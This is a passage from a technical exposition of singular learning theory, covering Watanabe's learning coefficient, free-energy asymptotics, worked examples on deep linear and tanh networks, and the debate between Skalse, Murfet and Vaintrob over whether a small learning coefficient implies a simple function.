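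The network $y=w_1w_2x+\text{noise}$ multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the true output is pure noise, the network matches the truth whenever $w_1w_2=0$, so the best weights form a cross made of the two axes. The extra expected loss compared with a best setting $w_0$ is $K(w)=L(w)-L(w_0)$, which in this example is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$.

At the centre of the cross, all second derivatives of $w_1^2w_2^2$ are zero, so the bowl is flat, the Gaussian integral is infinite, and $\frac12\log\det H$ is minus infinity. Elsewhere on the axes, $H$ has one zero eigenvalue, which causes the same failure. There is also no single $\hat w$ to expand around, because all pairs of weights with the same product fit the sample equally well. The first term of BIC is also unreliable. It uses the sample loss at the best-fitting weights in place of the sample loss at the truly best weights. This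 changes the free energy by $d/2$ on average in a regular model that contains the truth, but Watanabe points out that the change is much larger in a singular model.

A model that is not regular is *singular*. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that feedforward networks of ReLU neurons (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) have a non-invertible Fisher matrix at every nontrivial setting of the weights. They conclude that rejecting large networks because of their BIC penalty is a mathematical error.

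Removing the redundant parameters doesn't repair the derivation. At most points of the cross, moving in one direction leaves the function unchanged, and dropping that direction would leave a loss shaped like an ordinary bowl. At the centre, moving in either of two directions leaves the function unchanged, but moving in both at once changes it. In the 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan describes this as the reason the best weights don't form a smooth surface.

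### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Watanabe's approach replaces curvature with volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all weights with $K(w)<\varepsilon$. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, or real log canonical threshold, and the whole number $m$ is its *multiplicity*. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more of the prior remains as the tolerance tightens.

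If the prior is uniform on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and $K=w_1^2+w_2^2$, then the weights with $K\le\varepsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This disc covers a share $\pi\varepsilon/4$ of the square, so $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$.

If $K=w_1^2w_2^2$, the condition becomes $|w_1w_2|<\sqrt\varepsilon$. By symmetry, we can work in the quarter where both weights are positive. Write $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$. When $w_1$ is below $s$, every $w_2$ qualifies, and when $w_1$ is above $s$, $w_2$ has to be below $s/w_1$. The share is therefore

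$$V(\varepsilon)=s+\int_s^1\frac{s}{w_1}\,dw_1=s\Big(1+\log\frac1s\Big)=\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

This gives $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. At a tolerance of one in ten thousand, the cross-shaped region fills 5.6% of the square and the disc fills 0.008%. At one in a million, the shares are 0.8% and 0.00008%, so the ratio between them grows from about 700 to about 10,000.

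Steepness has no effect on $\lambda$. Replacing $w_1^2+w_2^2$ by $100(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller at every tolerance, but the exponent is still 1. When $K$ behaves like a sum of $d'$ squares in a model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d'/2$, so Murfet, Wei and colleagues treat $2\lambda$, which need not be a whole number, as the effective number of parameters.

Watanabe finds $\lambda$ in general using a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. After a suitable change of coordinates, any analytic $K$ (one that equals its own power series) is locally a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, times a positive factor that does not affect $\lambda$. The change of coordinates rescales volumes by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the ratios $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the largest number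 of coordinates that reach this minimum at a single point. The function $w_1^2w_2^2$ already has the required form, and the ratio is 1/2 for both coordinates. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, substituting $w_1=u_1$ and $w_2=u_1u_2$ gives $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ with a volume factor of $|u_1|$, so the ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$. Because the exponents are whole numbers, $\lambda$ is always rational, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes.

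Two rules from Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) often save this work. If $K$ is a sum of functions of separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of their coefficients. If $K$ is a product of such functions, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. His 2012 paper gives the example $K=(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$, from a small neural network with three parameters. Substituting $c'=ab+c$ gives $c'^2+a^2b^4$. The first term has coefficient 1/2. In the second term, $a^2$ and $b^4$ have coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, so their product has coefficient 1/4. The total is 3/4, half the coefficient of a regular model with three parameters.

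### The free energy and the generalisation error

The volume determines the free energy. Weights with $K(w)$ far above $1/n$ add almost nothing to $Z_n$, because the factor $e^{-nK(w)}$ is tiny. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. In a regular model $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which recovers the BIC penalty. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that in a singular model BIC typically overstates the penalty by $(d/2-\lambda)\log n$. PAC-Bayes bounds involve the same volume, since the divergence for a region of weights within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is about $\lambda\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

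The generalisation error follows from a simple identity. After $n$ examples, the Bayesian learner gives the next example the probability $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, so its log loss on that example is $F_{n+1}-F_n$. On average, then, the loss on a new example equals the increase in free energy. That increase is $L(w_0)$ plus $\lambda$ times $\log(n+1)-\log n$, which is close to $\lambda/n$. If the model contains the truth, $L(w_0)$ is the entropy of the source, and the expected KL divergence from the truth to the prediction is

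$$\mathbb E[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\Big(\frac1n\Big).$$

A bounded remainder could still fluctuate from one $n$ to the next, so this formula needs a separate proof, which Watanabe provides.

Add-one smoothing, which is Bayesian prediction for a regular model, gives a quick check. With three outcomes, the model has two free probabilities, so $\lambda=1$ and the error is about $1/n$. This matches the rate of $(K-1)/2n$ for $K$ outcomes.

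Unlike the classical bounds, $\lambda$ does not describe the gap between training and test error. In Watanabe's formulas, the average training loss of the Bayesian prediction is $L(w_0)+(\lambda-2\nu)/n$, where $\nu$ is called the singular fluctuation, so the gap is $2\nu/n$. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, but in a singular model they can differ.

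$\lambda/n$ also doesn't describe the error of a network with one fixed setting of the weights, such as the setting that best fits the sample. That error also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but with a different constant, generally larger than $\lambda$, which Murfet and colleagues describe as the maximum of a Gaussian process. The best-fitting weights are those that most closely match the random variation in the sample, and a large set of equally good weights gives more chances of a close match. Averaging over the set reduces this effect. In regular models the two constants are the same.

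### The assumptions

Like the classical bounds, the theorems assume independent examples from a single distribution. They also assume that the parameters lie in a bounded set and, as usually stated, that the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the best weights. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at the singularities, and Watanabe notes that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$. The advantage of a singular model therefore depends on the prior as well as the architecture.

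The loss must be an analytic function of the weights. This holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not generally for ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

A further condition, *relatively finite variance*, concerns the difference on each example between the loss at a setting $w$ and the loss at the best setting $w_0$. The average of this difference is $K(w)$, and the average of its square must be at most a constant times $K(w)$. This means the noise in the comparison must fade as $w$ becomes nearly as good as $w_0$. The condition always holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular. It can fail if neither is true, and probably neither is true of a network trained on photographs.

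For example, suppose a model of a fair coin allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6. Both have the same expected loss, so $K$ is zero for each, but their losses differ on every toss. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) finds that ties of this kind make a Bayesian learner's free energy and generalisation loss lower than the standard formulas give.

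The most restrictive assumption for deep learning is that the model stays fixed while $n$ goes to infinity. Networks such as the small Inception have far more weights than training examples, and at such sizes the "bounded" remainder can matter as much as the terms in the formula. With a standard normal prior, a single direction in which the loss has curvature $h$ adds exactly $\frac12\log(1+nh)$ to the free energy. If $h$ is 1/10,000 and $n$ is 50,000, that is 0.9 nats, whereas the leading term $\frac12\log n$ is 5.4. A network with many nearly flat directions can therefore have a much smaller complexity penalty at realistic sample sizes than $\lambda\log n$ suggests. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the expansion does not explicitly control the remainder at any finite sample size, and uses PAC-Bayes methods to develop a version that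 does.

### Values of λ for particular networks

Exact values of $\lambda$ are hard to derive. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the most realistic models with known values are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no activation function. For other networks, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling weights. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the formula for deep linear networks of any depth and width. The table gives the resulting values for networks with ten inputs, ten outputs, ten neurons in every hidden layer and no bias terms. The true map has rank 2, so the output depends on only two combinations of the inputs.

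| Weight matrices | Parameters $d$ | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 36 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 36 |

All five networks can express the same functions, which are all the linear maps from ten numbers to ten numbers. Depth changes only the parameter-function map, yet it lowers the Bayesian error on this task from $50/n$ to $36/n$. The size of the benefit depends on the true map. If that map has rank 8, $\lambda$ for two matrices is 49.5, only slightly below the value for plain linear regression. In experiments with small nonlinear networks, Murfet and colleagues also found that $\lambda$ rose with the complexity of the true function.

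Different weights can compute the same function even when the loss around them has a different shape. The *local learning coefficient* is the same exponent computed near one solution, and the overall $\lambda$ is the smallest local value among the best weights. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) analyse a linear network with three inputs, two hidden neurons, ten outputs and a true map of rank 1. Two of its perfect solutions give identical predictions but have local coefficients of 7 and 10.5.

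At a third perfect solution, curvature accounts for only part of the local coefficient. The loss curves upwards in 12 of the 26 directions, which together contribute 6. Some of the remaining directions raise the loss only at fourth order and add 1 in total, so the coefficient is 7. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds the same division in low-rank adaptation, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a product of two thin matrices instead of a full weight matrix. Each regular direction again contributes one half, and the rest of the coefficient comes from a smaller singular model.

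Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For example, suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 tanh neurons, and the true function is zero everywhere. To calculate the bound, we add the powers that appear in the Taylor series of tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on), smallest first, until the total reaches 100, the number of input weights. This takes ten powers, and the bound on $\lambda$ is half that number, or 5. With one input the bound agrees with known exact values, but with more inputs it can be higher than the exact value.

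This network has 200 weights, so BIC would replace $\lambda = 5$ with 100, half the number of weights. With 10,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 921 nats, while $\lambda\log n$ is 46 nats.

The general theorems do not cover ReLU networks, but Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound on the penalty for them. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generates the data and that the learner's network is at least as deep and wide. For bounded inputs, the penalty is then at most $\log n$ times half the number of parameters in the *generating* network. If that network has ten inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, it has 61 parameters, and the coefficient is at most 30.5 no matter how large the learner's network is. The extra neurons do not increase the bound because a sufficiently negative bias makes them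 output zero for every input, and their other weights can then vary freely. The same coefficient limits the generalisation error only if that error has a regular expansion in $1/n$, and they do not prove that it does.

### How a Bayesian learner chooses between two solutions

So far $\lambda$ has described the penalty for the best weights. The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of the weight space, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to compare two competing solutions. Suppose one solution is simpler, in the sense of having a local coefficient lower by $\Delta\lambda$, but has a loss higher by $\Delta L$. Ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds in its favour is

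$$\Delta\lambda\,\log n-\Delta L\,n.$$

The posterior prefers the simpler solution as long as $n/\log n$ is below $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$.

Suppose the simpler solution has 0.01 nats more loss and a $\lambda$ lower by 5. The odds turn against it when $n/\log n$ passes 500, at about 4,170 examples. They shift abruptly, from more than sixty million to one in its favour at 2,000 examples to about four to one in its favour at 4,000 and about nineteen to one against it at 4,500. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour the worse match to the true distribution over a long stretch of data, even though its model contains a better one.

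This preference improves prediction for part of that stretch. The more accurate solution has more effective parameters to estimate, which adds $5/n$ nats to its error. Below 500 examples this exceeds 0.01, so the simpler solution predicts better. Between 500 and 4,170 examples the more accurate solution would predict better, but the posterior still concentrates on the simpler one. At 2,000 examples the difference is 0.0075 nats per example. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) explains why this happens. The complexity term is $\lambda\log n$ in the total free energy, but only $\lambda$ in the generalisation loss multiplied by $n$, so the region with the lowest free energy is not always the one that predicts best.

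The figure of 4,170 depends on the omitted terms. If the bounded remainders of the two regions differ by 5 nats, the switch moves to about 3,600 or 4,700, depending on which region the difference favours. In large networks the remainders could differ by far more. Relatively finite variance is also not guaranteed in the region around the simpler solution, because that region does not contain the truth. In the interview with Filan, Murfet acknowledged that unknown lower-order terms could prevent such transitions in real systems, even toy ones.

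The calculation also describes what happens as a learner sees more examples, whereas training a network by gradient descent means taking more steps. Murfet said in the same interview that nobody had rigorously justified applying conclusions about the first to the second. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the free energy predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

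### A bound for learners that are not Bayesian

In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi tried to free the theory from its Bayesian learner and apply it to high-dimensional models. They first prove that at any local minimum of the expected loss, the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards is at most twice the local learning coefficient. From this they derive a generalisation bound. Let $w_0$ be a perfect solution with local coefficient $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-e^{-n\eta^2/2B^2}$, all weights within some distance $\delta$ of $w_0$ satisfy

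$$R(w)\;\le\;R_S(w)+96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda LB}{n}}+C\delta^2+\eta,$$

where $R$ is the expected loss, $R_S$ is the training loss, $B$ is an upper limit on the loss, and $L$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the solution.

The bound holds at every sample size and for any training method that ends near $w_0$. It does not explicitly contain the number of parameters, but it still requires an analytic loss and a model that contains the best possible predictor. The term $C\delta^2$ does not shrink with more data, and the result does not determine whether training will reach the neighbourhood of $w_0$, or which neighbourhood.

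The bound is also numerically weak. With $\lambda=7$ and $L=B=1$, the square-root term alone exceeds 1 until there are about 129,000 examples, so the bound is vacuous at 50,000. The proof first derives a version that uses the number of curved directions, then replaces that number with $2\lambda$, which is at least as large, so using the learning coefficient does not improve the bound. The result links $\lambda$ to the classical measures of complexity, but it does not extend the sharper formula $\lambda/n$ to networks trained by gradient descent.

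The table sets singular learning theory beside the two kinds of classical bound.

| | Uniform convergence | Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner assumed | Any method that picks a function from the class | Any method, with a prior fixed in advance | A Bayesian learner that averages over the posterior |
| Data regime | Independent examples, any sample size | Independent examples, any sample size; some versions handle text token by token | Independent examples, a fixed model, and $n$ going to infinity |
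| Measure of complexity | VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class | Description length of the chosen solution, or its KL divergence from the prior | The learning coefficient $\lambda$, which depends on the model, the prior and the truth |
| What is guaranteed | Training error close to test error for every function in the class, with high probability | An upper limit on the test error of the chosen solution, with high probability | The leading terms of the free energy, and an average KL divergence of $\lambda/n$ if the model contains the truth |
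| What is left out | Why networks that can fit random labels still generalise | Why training finds solutions with short descriptions | Gradient descent, the size of the error at a given finite $n$, and why natural data should give a small $\lambda$ |

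## Whether a small learning coefficient means a simple function

Explanations of generalisation based on singular learning theory often combine three claims: a Bayesian learner prefers solutions with a small learning coefficient λ, such solutions compute simple functions, and simple functions predict natural data well. Watanabe's theorems support only the first claim. The other two need separate arguments, and researchers dispute both.

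### Why a learner needs a preference

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that take and return whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose a learner observes that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. The other 16 inputs can have any outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Each possible value of $f(0)$ occurs in exactly $19^{15}$ of them, so a learner that starts with equal probability on every function still gives each value a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data. Whatever method a learner uses, its prediction of $f(0)$ is wrong for 18 out of every 19 functions that fit the observations, a result known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*.

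Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$, which gives $f(0)=0$. But the function

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

also fits, and it gives $f(0)=9$. The bounds for finite classes cannot decide between the two. The straight lines $a_1x+a_0$ form a class of 361 functions, of which only $f_1$ fits the data. The cubics $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ also form a class of 361 functions, of which only $f_2$ fits. Both classes are equally small, so both get the same guarantee that training error will be close to test error. Combining them into the class of all cubics does not help either. Nineteen cubics fit the three observations, one for each value of $f(0)$.

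The class containing $f_2$ looks contrived, because its leading terms come from a function built around the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the situation is formally symmetric once we set aside our prior preference for straight lines. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not work, because it fails badly on other functions that seem simple, such as the one that returns 0 for inputs up to 9 and returns 10 for larger inputs.

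A learner also can't get its first preference from experience. Even if past problems revealed whole functions $g_1,\dots,g_m$, predicting $g_{m+1}$ would itself be a learning problem, and the same counting argument would apply. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. In an infinite population, each creature computes one function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors have given the right outputs for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 gives the right output on the fourth day. Survivors do better than chance on a new input only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

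### Simplicity as program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. As with compression bounds, changing the programming language adds at most the length of a translator to the complexity. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns this measure into a Bayesian prior. It mixes the predictions of all programs, weighting a program of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$. In the example, a program for $f_2$ must contain the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which take about 13 bits and so lower its weight by a factor of about 7,000 relative to $f_1$.

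The mixture has a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the data come from. Let $\xi$ be the mixture, and let $\nu_i$ be one of its predictors, with weight $w_i$. The mixture's probability for any data $x$ is a sum that includes $w_i\nu_i(x)$, so it is at least that large. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$-\log \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log \nu_i(x)+\log\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A rival with a 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million binary symbols. Solomonoff induction describes an ideal learner with unlimited computation. No computer can run it exactly, because no program can determine in general whether other programs will ever produce more output.

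Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. Given a prior $\nu$, there is a code that describes each object $x$ in about $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$ bits, so the most probable objects have the shortest descriptions. For example, if a language reserved the single bit 0 for $f_2$ and began every other program with 1, $f_2$ would be the simplest function in that language. The limit on how much description lengths can differ between two languages does not prevent this in such a small problem. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that even Solomonoff's priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over sequences of any chosen length.

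They respond by dropping absolute simplicity and measuring program length relative to the information the learner already has, which they call its *information vantage point*. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the play with the words "Text of Hamlet", whereas anyone else needs the whole text. Formally, programs can consult a store of background information $q$, such as a snapshot of the web. If a better programming language exists, $q$ already contains it, and a short program can load it.

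They prove that any other predictor $p$ can outperform this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that $p$ contains and $q$ lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. Code in $p$ that is unrelated to the data does not raise this limit, however long the program is. A predictor that stores 1,000 bits of the test answers gains at most about 1,000 bits. They also show that no small program can create such information from nothing.

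As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantee ensures only that no realistic alternative will predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. It also does not establish that trained networks resemble the ideal, and they call the evidence for a resemblance preliminary. The lesson for singular learning theory is that complexity is always measured relative to a language, which for λ is the network's architecture and its prior over weights.

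### Skalse's argument

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argued that λ cannot explain generalisation. How a learner generalises depends on its inductive bias, which for a Bayesian learner with parameters comes from the prior over the parameters and the parameter-function map. Skalse argued that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Skalse also thought the limit of infinite data was the wrong place to look, since classical theory already explains why a model with finite VC dimension generalises given enough examples, and what remains to be explained is how networks generalise from relatively few.

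Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim about abstraction. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, so the theory does take the map into account. In the deep linear networks, for example, adding layers changed only the map, and λ fell from 50 to 36. But a weaker form of Skalse's conclusion still holds. Watanabe's theorems apply to every analytic map that meets their conditions, and they don't explain why a neural network's map should assign a small λ to the functions that occur in nature.

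Skalse's own explanation is based directly on the map from weights to functions. If random weights are exponentially more likely to give simple functions than complex ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like randomly sampling weights that fit the data, then training will usually find a simple function. Skalse thought that a small λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks too, but argued that assuming this much about the map makes singular learning theory unnecessary.

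### The polynomial example

To show that a small λ can go with a complex function, Skalse constructed a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. In the order of parameters that Daniel Murfet's reply to the post implies, the model is

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3\,x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4.$$

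Suppose the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$. The constant function 1 and the function $x^4$ both fit it, and the constant is intuitively the better guess. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has the smaller learning coefficient λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged at the parameters that give $x^4$.

The claim is wrong as stated. Suppose the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, and the outputs have Gaussian noise. Then $K$, the extra expected loss, behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so their contributions to λ add. If the true coefficient is 0 and the model computes it as a product of $k$ parameters, its term is $\theta_1^2\cdots\theta_k^2$, which has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of $k$. If the true coefficient is 1, the term is $(\theta_1\cdots\theta_k-1)^2$.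 The product has a nonzero slope wherever it equals 1, so this term also contributes 1/2, but with a multiplicity of 1. The five terms therefore give λ = 5/2 for both functions.

Only the multiplicity $m$ differs. When the terms of a sum have separate parameters, $m-1$ for the sum is the total of the terms' values of $m-1$. At the constant function, the four zero coefficients contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to $m-1$, so $m=11$. At $x^4$ they contribute 0, 1, 2 and 3, so $m=7$. A larger multiplicity lowers the free energy, so this version of the model favours the constant, contrary to Skalse's claim. A commenter objected that the constant had the lower λ, and Skalse replied that the parameters had been "the wrong way around" and changed them. If the constant term becomes the product of five parameters and the coefficient of $x^4$ a single parameter, the multiplicities swap while the values of λ stay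 equal, so the model favours $x^4$.

λ also does not distinguish the two functions when the only input is the original training input, $x=1$. The model's output there is the sum of the five coefficients, one of which is a single parameter. The output therefore always has a nonzero slope in that parameter, so λ is 1/2 at every solution.

The remaining preference can still be large. If each parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, the original model is about fifty times as likely to have all five coefficients within 0.01 of those of the constant function as within 0.01 of those of $x^4$. Reversing the order makes $x^4$ more likely by the same factor. Skalse's revised model is therefore biased towards the less plausible function, but the bias comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume, not from λ.

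A model with a single parameter makes the intended point properly:

$$f(x)=x^4+w^3(1-x^4).$$

It passes through (1, 1) for every $w$, equals $x^4$ at $w=0$, and equals the constant 1 at $w=1$. If the true function is $x^4$ and inputs other than $x=1$ also occur, $K$ is proportional to $w^6$, so λ = 1/6. If the true function is the constant, $K$ is proportional to $(w^3-1)^2$, which is approximately quadratic near $w=1$, so λ = 1/2.

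With $w$ uniform between −2 and 2, the learner assigns 5% probability to values of $w^3$ within 0.001 of 0, but only 0.017% to values within 0.001 of 1. Observing the point (1, 1) changes neither figure. With a larger number $n$ of examples, the expected KL divergence is about $1/(6n)$ if the true function is $x^4$ and $1/(2n)$ if it is the constant, so this learner needs three times as many examples to learn the constant as well as it learns $x^4$.

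The same set of functions can be written as $1+w^3(x^4-1)$, which swaps the two values of λ. The calculation stays the same if we replace $x^4$ with any other function that equals 1 at $x=1$, however complicated. Replacing $w^3$ with a high enough odd power of $w$ brings the smaller λ as close to zero as we like.

| Model | λ and $m$ at the constant 1 | λ and $m$ at $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen parameters, constant term from one | 5/2, 11 | 5/2, 7 |
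| Fifteen parameters, constant term from five | 5/2, 7 | 5/2, 11 |
| $x^4+w^3(1-x^4)$ | 1/2, 1 | 1/6, 1 |
| $1+w^3(x^4-1)$ | 1/6, 1 | 1/2, 1 |

### What Murfet and Skalse agree on

Murfet did not defend λ as a measure of simplicity in general. In the comments on Skalse's post, he distinguished Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits needed to specify a function on a universal computer, from the local learning coefficient, which measures how many more bits are needed to refine weights that are already almost right. By the volume formula, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so halving the tolerance divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, and specifying weights that are good enough takes about λ more bits. Murfet agreed that one can build a learner in which this refinement takes few bits near an implausible function and many near a plausible one.

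His main reply used the two questions about generalisation from the start of this account. He thought singular learning theory comes close to answering how overparameterised models can generalise at all, though researchers still have to show that the limit of infinite data is a fair guide, that Bayesian error resembles the test error of trained networks, and that relatively finite variance holds in practice. He considered the theory far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and added, "I could not have described it better myself".

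Murfet still saw progress in the way the theory restates the problem. If we draw one setting of the weights from the posterior instead of averaging over all of them, the expected loss on new data is about

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss at the best weights and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. Someone who wants to know why networks generalise on natural data can then ask why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are small there. Skalse accepted this as a relevant and nontrivial reduction but expected more from studying the parameter-function map. They also agreed that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think it answered both questions, and that its best prospects lay in explaining abrupt changes during training.

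Others in the discussion looked for a property of neural networks that the polynomials lack. One commenter pointed out that the products in Skalse's polynomial allow the same kinds of rescaling almost everywhere, whereas a ReLU network gains extra freedom when its function becomes simpler. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line with bends. If two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears, and the hidden bend can then move along the line without changing the function. A different commenter compared networks of different widths. If a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, a learner with four has one more than it needs, so its weights can vary in many ways without changing the function. The learner has less of this freedom if the generating network also has four. Nagayasu and Watanabe proved a related bound for ReLU networks.

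Skalse answered that such arguments hold for particular parametrisations and also need the assumption that small networks describe the world well. That assumption is about the data, so no theorem about λ can establish it, but the arguments do provide the facts about networks needed to answer Murfet's second question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related 2024 theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide feedforward networks, the functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionate share of the weight space. Narrow networks can encode small logic circuits, which are closely related to short programs but not identical to them. For instance, a function that needs a loop may have a short program but be awkward to implement in a feedforward network.

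### Vaintrob's objection about finite samples

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Bayesian learning as a model of training but doubts that exact singularities explain its behaviour at realistic sample sizes. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two reasons. First, in a model with many parameters, the terms that Watanabe's expansion omits can be very large until $n$ is enormous, in the worst case exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Second, almost any small change to the loss removes exact singularities.

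A tiny change to the loss can change λ substantially, even in a model with one parameter. If $K(w)=w^4$, then λ = 1/4. Adding $0.0001\,w^2$ makes the loss quadratic near its minimum, which raises λ to 1/2. But the added term dominates only where $K$ is below about $10^{-8}$, and a learner cannot detect differences that small with fewer than roughly 100 million examples. With a million examples, the learner behaves as if λ were still 1/4. Watanabe's theorem is true of this model, but its λ of 1/2 is the wrong value to use at that sample size.

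In this example, a nearby singular model would still give the right answer. Vaintrob argues that large networks often have no such substitute. One of his cases is a product of two matrices trained to match a target matrix. The formula for deep linear networks requires the target's rank, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. He notes that in trained networks, most singular values follow a power law, with the $i$-th proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth value is 16% of the first and the thousandth is 6%. No gap separates the large values from ones that could be treated as zero, and according to Vaintrob, any such cut-off gives the wrong prediction even for the growth rate of the free energy.

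His other case is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number. He uses an approximation for wide networks, which he says experiments confirm, that treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from the same distribution. To leading order, each neuron then adds a fixed amount to the effective number of parameters. This amount is an integral over the distribution, computed numerically, and is generally irrational, whereas a true learning coefficient must be rational.

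In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose an example that should favour the theory. A network with one input, 128 tanh neurons and no biases learns the function that is zero everywhere. He split the network's output into a series of increasingly wiggly polynomials. Their contributions to the loss shrink so fast that the number large enough to matter grows only like $(\log n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The effective λ should then grow at the same rate, and he reported that a sampling experiment matched this prediction. He took the true λ to be 64 and concluded that the effective value would reach it only at an astronomically large $n$.

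The figure of 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral researcher at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, pointed out that the true value is far smaller, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. The calculation that gave 5 for a similar network with 100 neurons gives about 5.65 for 128. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives a general upper bound for wide networks with $H$ hidden neurons, $M$ inputs and $N$ outputs:

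$$\lambda\;\le\;\frac M2\left(\frac{2NH^M}{(M-1)!}\right)^{\frac1{M+1}}.$$

For one input and one output, the bound is $\sqrt{2H}/2$, which is 8 when the width $H$ is 128. The bound always grows more slowly than the width, but with ten inputs it grows like $H^{10/11}$, which is almost proportional to the width.

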